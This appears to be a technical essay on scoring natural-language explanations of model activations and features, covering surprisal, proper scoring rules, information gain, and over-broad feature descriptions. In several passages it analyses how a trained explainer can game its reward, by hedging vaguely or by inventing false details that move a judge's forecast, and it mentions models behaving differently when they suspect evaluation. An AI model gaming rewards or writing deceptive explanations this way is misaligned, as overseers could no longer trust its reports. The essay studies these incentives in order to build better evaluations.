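Surprisal separates the true explanations much better, so an evaluator may prefer to keep it and add a rule about truth. The simplest rule is to give a true explanation its surprisal and a false one a score of 0. This fits Denamganaï's description of the verbalizer's task, but it encourages guessing. Suppose the explainer is certain that the conversation is about law and has to decide whether to name a trademark renewal. "A legal question" is sure to score 4.3 bits. The trademark explanation scores 9.0 bits if it is right, so it has the higher expected score if its chance of being right is above 48%.

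The same rule is too harsh on long explanations, because one wrong detail reduces the whole explanation's score to 0. Most claims in the released NLAs' explanations fail a source check, so nearly all of those explanations would score 0.

Subtracting points for false explanations discourages guessing. If a false explanation loses as many bits as it would have gained by being true, the trademark guess is worth making only when it is more than 74% likely to be true. A heavier penalty raises this threshold. The theory of semantic information doesn't determine how heavy the penalty should be, which depends on how much a false explanation harms the reader.

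An evaluator can instead score claim by claim, so that one error doesn't cancel the rest. A judge would split the explanation into separate claims, as Lek and colleagues do, then add the bits from each true claim and subtract the bits from each false one. Suppose five of the 50 legal conversations are about renewing something: two trademarks, two copyrights and a business licence. The true part of the copyright explanation, that the user asks a legal question about renewing something, is worth 7.6 bits. The false part, that the thing is a copyright, narrows those five conversations to two and is worth 1.3 bits. The explanation therefore scores 7.6 − 1.3 = 6.3 bits, more than the 4.3 for "a legal question".

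Someone who wants the gist of the conversation would agree with this ranking, but someone who has to tell trademark cases from copyright cases would not. The result also depends on how the judge splits the text into claims, because the copyright explanation is false if treated as a single claim. The judge needs a separate rule for unsupported claims, since a claim about what the model is planning can be true even if nothing in the conversation supports it.

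During training, Bazzani and Mossing supplemented the usual reward for rebuilding the activation with a judge that rewarded each verifiably true claim and penalized each verifiably false one. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became "vague and hedgy". Using it only for a final 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training, made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the explanations less often mentioned concepts that they had artificially added to the activations.

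An NLA can earn more of this extra reward by replacing a specific name that might be wrong with a general claim that is more likely to be true. Weighting each true claim by its surprisal would reduce that incentive.

### Themes and details

How much an explainer loses by being vague depends on how reliable its specific claims are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text that resembled pretraining data and found that its claims about themes held up more often than its specific claims. Their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also sorted the claims by specificity, from themes such as the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty to named entities and supposed quotations.

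Most of the false claims were still related to the text. In one case, the NLA named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as a source mentioned in the text, which was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the Haiku judge is generally reliable but sometimes puts claims in the wrong category.

Part of the difference would appear even if the NLA were guessing, for the reason Meehl gave about common traits. A claim with 30% coverage is true of 30% of passages, while a claim with 0.1% coverage is true of one in a thousand. A narrow claim that is true half the time can therefore be much better evidence that the NLA is using the activation than a broad claim that is true 90% of the time.

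Haiku's categories are also only a rough guide to coverage. The Joseon dynasty is a theme but very few passages are about it, while "the text quotes somebody" is a detail but fits a great many.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for several of a passage's last ten tokens. They use this repetition as a sign of reliability, but it may partly reflect how broad the claim is, since a passage's theme usually changes more slowly than its details.

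The trade-off between truth and specificity can be made exact for a score that works claim by claim. Suppose a claim adds $s$ bits if it is true and costs $\lambda s$ bits if it is false, and that it is true with probability $p$. Including it raises the expected score only if

$$ps - (1-p)\lambda s > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty, every guess is worth including. With $\lambda = 1$, a claim has to be right more than half the time to be worth including, and with $\lambda = 4$, more than 80% of the time. The number of bits cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a theme and a detail. Details are right less often, so an explainer should generally drop them first as the penalty rises.

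Some of those details are useful even when they are wrong. An explanation that names the wrong Joseon king still points the reader to the right dynasty, and if nothing else in the explanation mentions the dynasty, removing the king removes that information too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA explanations for their themes and being sceptical of individual claims. A reader who does this can still learn the dynasty from the wrong king, but a score that marks the claim as false gives no credit for that information.

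## Proper scoring rules: how much a description improves a forecast

An evaluator can give credit for such partial information by treating the explanation as evidence for a forecast. A judge who hasn't seen the source text gives a probability for a checkable statement, such as "this conversation is about law". The judge then reads the explanation and gives a new probability. The evaluator looks up the answer and scores both forecasts. The difference between the two scores measures how much the explanation helped.

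The evaluator doesn't have to split the explanation into claims or decide whether it is true. An explanation like "The model is processing text" gives the judge no reason to change the forecast, so it scores zero. A false explanation loses points if it moves the forecast away from the correct answer. But the evaluator needs a rule for scoring probabilities, and some natural choices reward the judge for overstating its confidence.

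### Rewarding honest forecasts

Suppose the judge's score is the probability it gave to the correct answer. A judge that is 70% sure of "yes" would expect a score of 0.58 from saying 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.70 from saying 100%, so it can raise its expected score by claiming to be certain. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives this linear score as an example of a rule that is intuitively appealing but improper.

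A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The idea comes from weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". John McCarthy stated the general condition for a rule to be proper in 1956.

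Let $p$ be the stated probability of "yes", and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The two best-known strictly proper rules are

$$\text{logarithmic score} = \begin{cases}\log p & \text{if } y = 1\\ \log(1-p) & \text{if } y = 0\end{cases} \qquad \text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2$$

A higher logarithmic score is better, and a lower Brier score is better. To see why the logarithmic score rewards honesty, suppose the judge believes that the probability of "yes" is $q$. Its expected score for saying $p$ is

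$$L(p) = q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

With natural logarithms, the derivative is

$$L'(p) = \frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is positive when $p$ is below $q$, zero when $p = q$ and negative when $p$ is above $q$. The expected score is therefore highest when the judge reports the probability it actually assigns. Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the unit.

The expected cost of saying something else is

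$$L(q) - L(p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A judge who is 70% sure but says 95% expects to lose 0.47 bits. For the Brier score, the expected cost is $(p-q)^2$.

### Information gain

The information gain of an explanation $e$ is the improvement in the judge's logarithmic score on the actual answer $y$:

$$\text{gain} = \log_2 p(y \mid e) - \log_2 p(y)$$

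Suppose 5% of conversations are about law, and this one is. A judge who knows only the base rate starts at 5%.

| Explanation | New forecast | Information gain | Improvement in Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the model is processing text" | 5% | 0 bits | 0 |
| "a legal question" | 95% | +4.2 bits | +0.90 |
| a misleading text, such as "a recipe" | 0.5% | −3.3 bits | −0.09 |

The logarithmic score penalises the misleading text nearly as much as it rewards the good one, while the Brier score barely penalises it. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For example, one explainer might move the forecast to 95% for half of the legal conversations and to 0.5% for the other half. A second, more cautious explainer might move it to 20% for all of them. If they do equally well on the other conversations, the logarithmic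 score ranks the cautious explainer higher, while the Brier score ranks the first one higher. Which score is more suitable depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do.

Information gain also penalizes false explanations, which coverage does not. Suppose the judge has to identify which of the 1,000 conversations an activation came from, and starts by giving each the same probability. If it fully trusts the explanation "a legal question", it will divide its probability equally among the 50 legal conversations. If the explanation is true, the correct conversation's probability rises from 1/1,000 to 1/50, a gain of 4.3 bits, which is the explanation's surprisal. A more careful judge might keep 10% for the other 950 conversations. It would gain 4.2 bits if the explanation is true and lose 3.2 bits if it is false. The size of the penalty depends on how much the judge trusts the explainer,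 so the evaluator doesn't have to set it.

The evaluator must test conversations of all kinds. If an explainer called every conversation a legal question and the judge always accepted that description, the explainer would gain 4.2 bits on each legal conversation and lose 4.2 bits on each of the others, for an average of −3.8 bits.

Even a perfect explainer can't average 4.2 bits on this question. For a conversation that isn't about law, the judge already gives the right answer a probability of 95%, and certainty would add only 0.07 bits. The highest possible average is

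$$0.05 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.05} + 0.95 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

This number is the entropy of the answer, meaning the judge's average uncertainty before reading anything. A judge who said 95% for every legal conversation and 1% for all others would gain 0.27 bits on average. A yes/no question can yield at most 1 bit on average, and only if its answers are evenly split.

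An evaluator may want to report the gain as a share of the maximum. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this division generally makes a score improper when the divisor is calculated from the same outcomes. Subtracting the first forecast's score keeps the score proper if that forecast is already fixed. But if one judge makes both forecasts and is rewarded for the gain, it can increase its reward by deliberately making a poor first forecast.

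### Mutual information and imperfect judges

If the judge's probabilities are correct both before and after it reads the explanation, its average gain equals the mutual information between the explanation $E$ and the answer $Y$. This is the amount by which the explanation reduces uncertainty about the answer:

$$I(Y;E) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid E)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the answer, and $H(Y \mid E)$ is the entropy that remains once the explanation is known. Other strictly proper rules have their own measures of uncertainty. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) pairs the Brier score with Gini impurity, the chance that two independent draws give different answers.

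An obvious objection is that real judges are miscalibrated, so the things they call 80% likely don't happen 80% of the time. Write $\pi$ for the correct probabilities, $p$ for the judge's, and $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Then

$$\text{average gain} = I(Y;E) - \mathbb{E}_e\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid e)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid e)\big) + D(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

The second term is the penalty for misreading the explanation, and it can only lower the average gain. The third term is larger when the judge's starting forecast is worse, so a generic explanation can earn points by correcting that forecast. Suppose the judge wrongly starts at 20% for law. A text that states only that few conversations are about law, and so lowers the forecast to 5%, gains 0.14 bits on average. That is almost half the maximum, for a text that describes no particular conversation. The evaluator can prevent this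 by telling the judge the base rate first, or by comparing the explanation with a control text instead of with no text.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, found severely miscalibrated forecasts when they tested explanations of planned machine-learning experiments. DeepSeek V4 Pro forecast the result of each experiment from a description alone, with an explanation of why the planned change should work, or with an explanation from another case. It also gave an interval that should have contained the result 80% of the time. On one set of 24 tasks, the intervals contained the result 51.4% of the time with the description alone. With the explanations, the intervals were 21% wider but contained the result only 49.3% of the time.

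The same study gives a reason not to treat agreement between judges as evidence that an explanation is informative. On a set of experiments about predicting chemical activity, explanations brought pairs of repeated forecasts 64.5% closer together on average, but the forecasts' average error hardly changed. Borrowed explanations brought them 59.1% closer. In a separate check, Ning and colleagues wrote their own explanation of a known mechanism, and it did reduce the forecaster's error, so the forecaster could use at least some kinds of explanation.

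### V-information

A judge may also fail to use information because it is too hard to extract. An encrypted copy of a conversation has the same mutual information with the topic as the original, but it would help no reader without the key. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for such cases, called V-information. It counts only what a stated family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors can use:

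$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(E \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid E)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid E)$ is the lowest average logarithmic loss a predictor in the family can achieve when it sees the explanation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without it. If the family contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. For limited families it is usually smaller, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation alone, such as decrypting a conversation.

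This suits explanations well, because an activation already contains everything an explainer can learn from it. The explainer's job is to put some of that information into a form a reader can use.

V-information is never negative, because it averages over many cases and uses the best predictor from a family that must allow predictors to ignore their input. Its single-case version has the same form as information gain and can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. The average gain of one fixed judge can also be negative, because the judge may trust bad explanations.

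The result also depends on what the judge already knows. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt and colleagues (2021) measured how much a network's representation adds to a baseline by comparing a predictor given only the baseline with one given both. An evaluator of explanations could likewise show the judge the conversation before the first forecast. The description "A legal question" would then improve the forecast by close to 0 bits, compared with 4.2 bits for a judge who hasn't seen the conversation.

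### Ratings, accuracy and correlation

Unlike a score for a forecast, an accuracy rating of, say, three points out of four can't be shown to be too high by a later outcome, so a judge isn't penalized for rating platitudes generously.

Another common measure is accuracy, which converts each forecast to a yes or no, usually at 50%, and reports the share that are right. Gneiting and Raftery classify it as proper but not strictly proper. A judge can't improve its expected score by misreporting its belief, but a judge that believes 51% can report 99% and expect the same score. Accuracy also stays the same when a forecast changes without crossing the threshold. An explanation that raised the forecast for law from 5% to 45% would gain 3.2 bits but leave accuracy unchanged.

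Some studies report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would not change it.

Pearson correlation has a similar weakness. A judge who assigns 2% to every true statement and 1% to every false one gets the same perfect correlation as a judge who assigns 99% and 1%. Evaluators of feature descriptions have often used correlation, as in simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature is active at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. This can still expose a generic description, because predictions that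 are the same for every token don't correlate with anything. But it doesn't test whether the predictions have the right level of confidence.

### The surprisal score

Paulo and colleagues proposed a score for feature descriptions that is close to information gain. They called it surprisal scoring, but it concerns the probability of a passage's words, not the description's coverage. It works as follows:

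1. A language model, in their case the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, reads a few sample descriptions, each followed by passages that fit it. It then reads the description being scored.
2. The evaluator adds a passage and measures the model's loss on it, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the passage's tokens.
3. The evaluator replaces the description with a fixed pseudo-explanation, "Various unrelated sentences", and measures the loss on the same passage again.
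4. The drop in loss is the description's value for that passage.
5. The evaluator repeats this for passages that activate the feature and passages that don't, and computes the AUROC of the values.

If $x$ is the passage, $z$ the description and $\tilde z$ the pseudo-explanation, the value in step 4 is

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

This is information gain with the passage itself as the outcome and a control text in place of no text. A description such as "text" should change the loss by about the same amount for activating and non-activating passages, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5. However, AUROC depends only on the order of these changes, so a description that made every activating passage more likely, and no other passage, would get the same score whether the increase was slight or vast.

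Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions matched passages, and calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and each automatic score. The correlation was 0.34 for the surprisal score, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing, in which a model uses the description to classify passages or marked words. But the raters judged one passage at a time, which makes it hard to notice that a description is too broad, so their low agreement with the surprisal score is only weak evidence against it. Across 800 descriptions, the surprisal score agreed fairly well with detection (0.62) but poorly with simulation (0.15).

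Paulo and colleagues thought the set-up could be improved. When they later compared ways of writing descriptions, they replaced the surprisal score with fuzzing, detection and a text-similarity score that takes little compute. It is unclear whether anybody still uses the surprisal score.

They also used the calculation in reverse to score descriptions of what a feature does to a model's output. They had the model write text with the feature artificially changed and text without the change, then measured how much more probable the description was after the first than after the second. Real descriptions scored higher than random ones. A strong enough change can make the model produce the same output every time, which is easy to describe, so scores are comparable only for changes of equal strength.

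### Predicting what a model will do

Forecasts can also be about the model's behavior. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark of this kind, *ALMANACS*. They collected yes/no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety and recorded how likely two small language models were to answer yes. GPT-4 then predicted this probability for new questions, given ten similar questions and the model's answers, with or without explanations of those answers. They never gave GPT-4 an explanation for the question it was predicting, because that could give away the answer.

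The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, which is equivalent to the logarithmic score. Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation, including the model's own reasons for its answers and lists of the words it gave most attention. Averaged over the topics, none outperformed the control without explanations. On one topic, the model's own reasons made predictions worse, raising the average divergence for one of the models from 0.12 to 0.27. GPT-4's predictions did improve when it was given explanations that Mills and colleagues knew to be correct.

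Both models tested in *ALMANACS* are now very old, but its choice of questions is still instructive. Mills and colleagues avoided questions with objectively right answers, such as calculus problems. If a model usually solves such problems correctly, a calculus lesson would help a judge predict its answers, even though the lesson contains no information about the model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a much more demanding test. Their pipeline, CHIVE, looks for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

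Each such edit yields a claim that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. A second model reads the conversation and gives the probability that the claim is true. It can do this with the conversation alone, or after querying an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled features. The conversation is available both times, so the comparison measures what the tool adds to it. Karvonen and colleagues tested three predictor models on 1,294 claims about Gemma and reported the AUROC:

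| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's forecasts, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's significantly worse. The tools changed Opus's forecasts, mostly towards "the edit will have no effect". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit had an effect, but rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't.

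The predictors gave probabilities, but Karvonen and colleagues scored them by accuracy and AUROC, neither of which is strictly proper. They give the probabilities for four cases that they chose to illustrate how the NLA can help or mislead, from which the information gain follows:

| What Gemma did | Was the claim true? | Probability without NLA | Probability with NLA | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
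| Misexplained a piece of decompiled code | yes | 25% | 72% | +1.5 bits |
| Recommended a chatbot model that can't write text | no | 50% | 25% | +0.6 bits |
| Looked up a Twitch channel the user hadn't named | yes | 56% | 32% | −0.8 bits |
| Invented an actor's charity work | yes | 34% | 20% | −0.8 bits |

In the last case, the forecast was already on the wrong side of 50%, so accuracy would not change. Under the logarithmic score, it is about as bad as the Twitch case.

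CHIVE also shows how much the result depends on the judge. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five judges of different strengths. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. They improved the forecasts of the weakest judges but worsened those of the strongest, which were already good from the conversation alone. A reported gain therefore means little unless the evaluator names the judge.

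### Choosing the questions

NLAs failed on CHIVE, but Lek and colleagues' judge successfully used NLA explanations to pick out a passage's real continuation. These results are compatible because the two experiments tested for different information. A text can contain plenty of information about what a passage says and almost none about why the model responded as it did. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 true claims about Gemma and found that the NLA had explicitly stated the causal relationship for only three. It mentioned supporting clues more often, but these added almost nothing to what Opus could learn from the conversation.

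The objection that the evaluator's questions determine what counts as informative is therefore correct. The trademark example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a judge answers two questions about one of the two trademark conversations among the 1,000.

| Explanation | Gain on "Is it about law?" | Gain on "Is it about renewing a trademark?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the model is processing text" | 0 bits (5% → 5%) | 0 bits (0.2% → 0.2%) |
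| "a legal question" | +4.2 bits (5% → 95%) | +4.2 bits (0.2% → 3.8%) |
| "the user asks how to renew a trademark" | +4.2 bits (5% → 95%) | +8.8 bits (0.2% → 90%) |
| "the user asks how to renew a copyright" | +4.2 bits (5% → 95%) | −3.3 bits (0.2% → 0.02%) |

An evaluator who asked only about law would give the last three explanations the same score, even though one of them is false. Only questions that separate similar cases can reward specific explanations, and some researchers build this into the score by comparing the right input's probability with those of close alternatives. The generic text gains nothing on either question, and it would gain nothing on any other, provided the judge's starting forecast is sound.

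Questions with checkable answers may also be unrepresentative. Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without an interpretability tool, by editing the prompt. Such tools matter most when no such test exists, for example when asking whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their benchmark is only a proxy for these cases but regard failure on it as a bad sign.

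### Truthful judges and untruthful writers

Under a proper scoring rule, the judge gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimates. The rule doesn't guarantee that honesty is also best for the explainer, because the explainer only influences those estimates. An explainer trained to maximize information gain does best by writing whatever text moves the judge's forecast closest to the truth, even if that text is false.

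Suppose an explainer assigns a 90% probability to a conversation being about law. If it writes "probably a legal question", a judge that discounts hedged language might raise its own probability from 5% to only 30%. If the explainer instead invents a detail and writes "a tenant is suing a landlord over a deposit", the judge might go to 90%, which matches the explainer's probability. The expected gain is 2.3 bits for the honest description and 3.4 bits for the invented one. If the judge took "probably" to mean 90%, inventing a detail would not increase the expected gain.

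The evaluator can make inventing details riskier by choosing some questions after the explainer has written its text. If 1% of conversations mention a landlord and the invented lawsuit raises the judge's forecast of a mention to 80%, the explainer loses 2.3 bits on that question when no landlord appears, about twice what it gained by inventing the lawsuit.

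## Over-broad and duplicate descriptions of features

Most scores for feature descriptions measure how well a judge who has read the description can predict where the feature is active. The scores depend heavily on which texts the evaluator includes, because an over-broad description causes errors only on texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

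Simulation scoring demands the most of the judge, which must predict the activation strength at every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Bills and colleagues tested each neuron on ten passages, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a current version of the method, with Gemini Flash as the judge.

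Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that take less compute and need only yes/no answers. In detection, the judge sees five passages at a time and picks the ones on which the feature is active. Given the description "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", it should pick a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, the evaluator also marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. It should accept a mark on "tight end" in the Gronkowski passage and reject a mark on "about" in a passage about offensive line coaches.

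To compare ways of writing descriptions, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 active passages and 100 inactive ones. They took ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, so the test covered weak activations as well as strong ones. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active passages the judge accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects. A judge that accepts every passage scores 0.5, the same as one that guesses at random.

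At 2024 prices, scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 70B would cost an estimated $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on how the judge output its predictions.

A gap between a description's detection and fuzzing scores can show what the description is missing. A description that names the right words but not the contexts they must appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. *DECODE* (2026) treats the opposite pattern as a sign that the description captures the overall context but misses which tokens matter.

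Detection catches descriptions of the wrong feature. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which is mainly about cues in the test items that give away the answers, one judge's balanced accuracy on detection was 0.803 with the right descriptions and 0.504 with shuffled ones. But a description can be about the right feature and still be much too broad.

### The word "stop"

EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, illustrated this in 2024 with an example from earlier work on SAEs. A feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Two plausible descriptions are wrong in opposite ways:

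- "The word 'stop'" is too broad. It has perfect recall, meaning that it fits all the texts on which the feature is active. It has low precision, because the feature is inactive on most of the texts that it fits.
- "'Stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has perfect precision but low recall, because it misses "won't stop".

The broad description would do well on all three tests. In simulation, the judge would predict a high value wherever "stop" appears, which is right for the strongly active passages, and random passages seldom contain the word. In detection, the judge would accept every active passage and correctly reject nearly every random one. In fuzzing, it would accept marks on "stop" and reject marks on other words, which is almost always correct. None of the tests is likely to include a passage about a bus stop. Paulo and colleagues' surprisal score has the same weakness if the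 inactive passages are random.

Detection and fuzzing would both give a completely generic description, such as "text", a score of about 0.5, because a judge who read it would accept every passage. These tests therefore penalize generic descriptions, but they can fail to penalize descriptions that are specific enough to exclude most random text and still far too broad for the feature.

### Does the neuron respond to all and only the described inputs?

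In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test. They read each description as the claim that a neuron is active on all the strings the description refers to and on no others, and looked for counterexamples to both parts of the claim.

"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" tested 300 of the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All 300 had simulation scores of at least 0.8 and came from the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons. To check whether a description was too broad, the paper used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a test sentence for the neuron. To check whether it was too narrow, the paper searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to decide whether the description covered them.

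The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56. One neuron was described as responding to days of the week. This was too broad, because the neuron activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and also too narrow, because it activated on a sentence about Philadelphia.

The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores, though Huang and colleagues included only descriptions with high simulation scores, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Still, a simulation score of 0.8 or more clearly did not guarantee that a description was accurate.

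Huang and colleagues use an example to explain why simulation scoring can miss an over-broad description. A neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the description covers is wrong. Simulation scoring would reveal this only if one of the five random passages contained "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%. In their own test, about half of the sentences written for the description would contain "2001".

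However, their precision figure does not measure precision on ordinary text, because GPT-3.5 listed examples without regard to how often they occur, so a rare word could count as much as a common one.

### How a 99.5% score can hide 1% precision

Suppose a feature is active on 100 texts out of a million, or 1 in 10,000. Its description fits 10,000 texts, including all 100 active ones. The following table compares it with an exact description, one that is too narrow, and "text":

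| Description | Texts it fits | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Too narrow | 50, all active | 50% | 100% | 0.750 | 0.67 |
| Too broad | 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| "text" | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 0.500 | 0.0002 |

The broad description covers a hundred times as many texts as it should but loses only 0.005 in balanced accuracy, while the narrow one misses half the active texts and loses 0.25. An explainer trained to maximize this score would therefore learn to prefer overly broad descriptions to overly narrow ones.

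The reason is that balanced accuracy treats active and inactive texts as equally common. Let $b$ be the share of all texts on which the feature is active, $r$ the description's recall, and $f$ the share of inactive texts that it wrongly fits. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Here $f$ is 0.0099, which is small in the first formula. In the second, it is about a hundred times larger than $b$, so wrong matches far outnumber right ones. To reach even 50% precision, the description could wrongly fit at most about one inactive text in 10,000.

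A detection test with 100 inactive texts is far too small to estimate the precision, even for an evaluator who knows $b$. On average, the broad description would wrongly fit one of the 100 texts, but 37% of the time it would fit none of them and get a perfect score. If the judge wrongly accepted exactly one text, the 95% confidence interval for $f$ would be 0.025% to 5.4%, so the precision could be anywhere from 0.2% to 28%.

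Surprisal shows the size of the error more clearly. The broad description covers 1% of texts, which gives it 6.6 bits, while the exact one has 13.3 bits, so the broad description leaves out half of the information about where the feature is active. But surprisal alone would not show that the narrower description is the right one, since the broad one would be right for a feature active on all 10,000 texts it covers.

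### Which measures notice a wrong description

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested the measures themselves. They began with neurons whose correct concept they knew and a list of which inputs contained that concept. They then damaged the list in two ways and checked whether each measure gave the damaged version a lower score:

1. In the missing labels test, they removed the concept from a random half of the inputs that had it. This imitates a description that is too narrow.
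2. In the extra labels test, they added the concept to random inputs until twice as many had it. This imitates a description that is too broad.

Recall and precision are both necessary tests of a description. For example, a neuron might respond to pets and be tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" gets perfect recall even though it is too broad, and "dog" and "cat" each get perfect precision even though they are too narrow. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

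Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on vision and language models with 18 measures. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in these experiments and in simulations of ideal neurons. The table gives the experimental results for some of the measures:

| Measure | Neurons whose score fell when the description was too narrow | Neurons whose score fell when it was too broad | Passed? |
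| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, random inputs only | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for a "yes" changes. Cosine similarity also passed, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

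The measures failed mainly because concepts were rare. When a concept applied to more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall detected the broader description. SAE features are often so rare that they are active on only 1 text in 10,000. For such a feature, doubling the number of texts that a perfect description covers would lower balanced accuracy by only 0.00005, while F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67.

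The two rows for correlation differ only in the choice of inputs. In the top-and-random version, half the inputs came from the 0.2% that activated the neuron most. For the broad description in the worked example, a judge that answers only yes or no gives a correlation of about 0.10 across all million texts, but 0.99 on a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

When a real description is too broad, the extra inputs it covers are related to the correct ones, not random. For example, "animal" covers bears and monkeys as well as pets. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They also checked whether each measure gave correct descriptions higher scores than incorrect ones for neurons with a known function. Correlation on random inputs did best, and top-and-random correlation was among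 the worst.

They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. Random sampling is also impractical, because a sample needs about a million texts to include 100 on which the example feature is active, and a judge would have to read them all. Evaluators therefore oversample active texts.

### Close negatives

A solution that takes fewer resources is to look for texts that don't activate the feature but that an over-broad description is likely to predict will. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find these hard negatives, which they call "close negative sentences". They found that these sentences disproved descriptions more effectively and exposed biases in existing methods. They also improved the descriptions by splitting them into structured components and revising them repeatedly.

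For the "stop" feature, close negatives might include "the bus stop" and "please stop". The description "the word 'stop'" fits all of these, so its balanced accuracy would fall from nearly 1 to 0.5 if they were the only inactive texts the evaluator used.

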